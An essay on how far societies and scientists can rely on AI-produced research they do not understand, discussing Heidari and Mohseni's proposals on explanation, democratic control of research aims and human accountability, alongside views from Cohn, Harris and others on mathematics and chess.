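Chess is an unusually favourable case for trusting a machine. The program is built to win, which is also the player's goal, the rules define exactly what counts as winning, and a bad move can lose only a game. A government that followed an AI system's unexplained economic plan would have none of these assurances.

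Heidari and Mohseni point out that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing how it works, and still prescribe lithium with the same gap in their knowledge. If an AI-designed treatment succeeded in clinical trials, they would let patients have it while researchers tried to explain it, because refusing to use it could lead to deaths.

However, a trial can miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 volunteers suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. Among ten million patients, that would be 10,000 people. If doctors understood how the drug works, they might know which patients to watch. They could also begin with fewer patients and monitor them closely, which is slower but doesn't require understanding how the drug works.

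Heidari and Mohseni want researchers to first explain the results whose failure would be damaging or hard to reverse. In exceptional emergencies, they would let AI do research that no human understands, if a democratic process approved this and the public knew. A legislature may be too slow in an epidemic, so a country would probably have to agree on the rules beforehand.

### Choosing the aims and answering for the results

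Heidari and Mohseni argue that an AI system should not choose what research to pursue, even if it knew exactly what people valued and could pick the research that would serve them best. They compare such a system to a machine that could predict an election with certainty. Its prediction would not replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from citizens having deliberated and voted. Similarly, they argue, people work out what they care about partly by debating what to study.

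This is a good reason for people to set the goals of research, but those people need not be scientists. A parliament could ask AI to explain the options, choose between cancer research and fusion research, and leave the work to machines.

Heidari and Mohseni also want researchers to keep authority over hypotheses, methods and interpretations. The comparison with elections supports this less, because a vote can't make a faulty method work. The comparison does apply to some technical choices that involve values, such as how much evidence to require before approving a potentially harmful drug.

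The Leiden Declaration makes human authors responsible for every claim in their papers, including those that AI supplied. Alpöge could answer for the correctness of his Riemann proof without mastering all of the mathematics, because anyone could run the checkers. In a field without such checkers, a scientist who signs a report she can't assess can be blamed for its errors, but her signature does little to protect the public from them.

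Heidari and Mohseni therefore ask that a named person adopt an AI proposal for reasons he or she can state, rather than just sign it, and have real authority to reject it. That authority could become a formality if the machine were nearly always right or produced hundreds of proposals a day.

Heidari and Mohseni leave open the possibility that AI systems could one day be accountable. Current systems have no reputation to lose, and a profession can't sanction them as it does its members. If future systems could answer for their claims as scientists do, they think it would be hard to deny those systems the same standing. Society would then have to decide how much control over the direction of research to share with them.

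### Roles that improve science and roles that people value

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) believes that scientific results would get worse if people gave up their role in producing them. He argues that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack the crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know, and might ask the wrong question and get an answer to it.

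Cohn's argument is a strong objection to an oracle that only answers what people ask. It is weaker against a system that could notice the confusion and suggest a better question, as a good mathematician does for an engineer. The argument shows that somebody has to understand the problem, but an AI system might be able to do that.

Human checking is more clearly useful at present. Without a check that is independent of the AI systems, nobody can yet confirm that they are reliable in new areas or that they pursue the aims people give them. Heidari and Mohseni concede that this reason would be weaker if someone solved the problem of aligning AI with human aims and could prove it.

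Chess again suggests that a useful human role can be temporary. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters with computers. For a while, people who were good at working with chess programs could improve on the programs' play. The programs have since become so strong that a human partner rarely helps. Science is much more varied than chess, so human scientists may not lose their role in every field, or in all fields at the same time.

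People still play chess, and millions follow human champions whom a phone could beat. Mathematicians may likewise value doing the work themselves. In Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*, Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the medallists who signed the September statement, says that being dropped on the summit of Everest is very different from climbing it. The article replies that humanity is hardly worse off for having the extra knowledge. Both can be true, because mathematicians can lose the experience of making a discovery while everyone else benefits from the result.

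In *mathematics is not rational really* (Silicon Reckoner), Michael Harris, a member of the Leiden working group, compares the declaration's ethical foundations to Aristotle's view of the good life and acknowledges that there is "nothing rational" about them. Other people could reason just as well from opposite values. He regards the vision of a mathematics without mathematicians as equally political.

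The difference matters most for funding. Governments fund research largely because they expect useful results. If human researchers no longer improved those results, governments would need another reason to pay them. Governments fund orchestras and museums for other reasons, but on a much smaller scale. A government that wanted its citizens to understand science might pay for teaching and explanation instead of discovery. Universities could then judge students by what they can explain without help. Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’* that Tao and other mathematicians already want stronger oral examinations.
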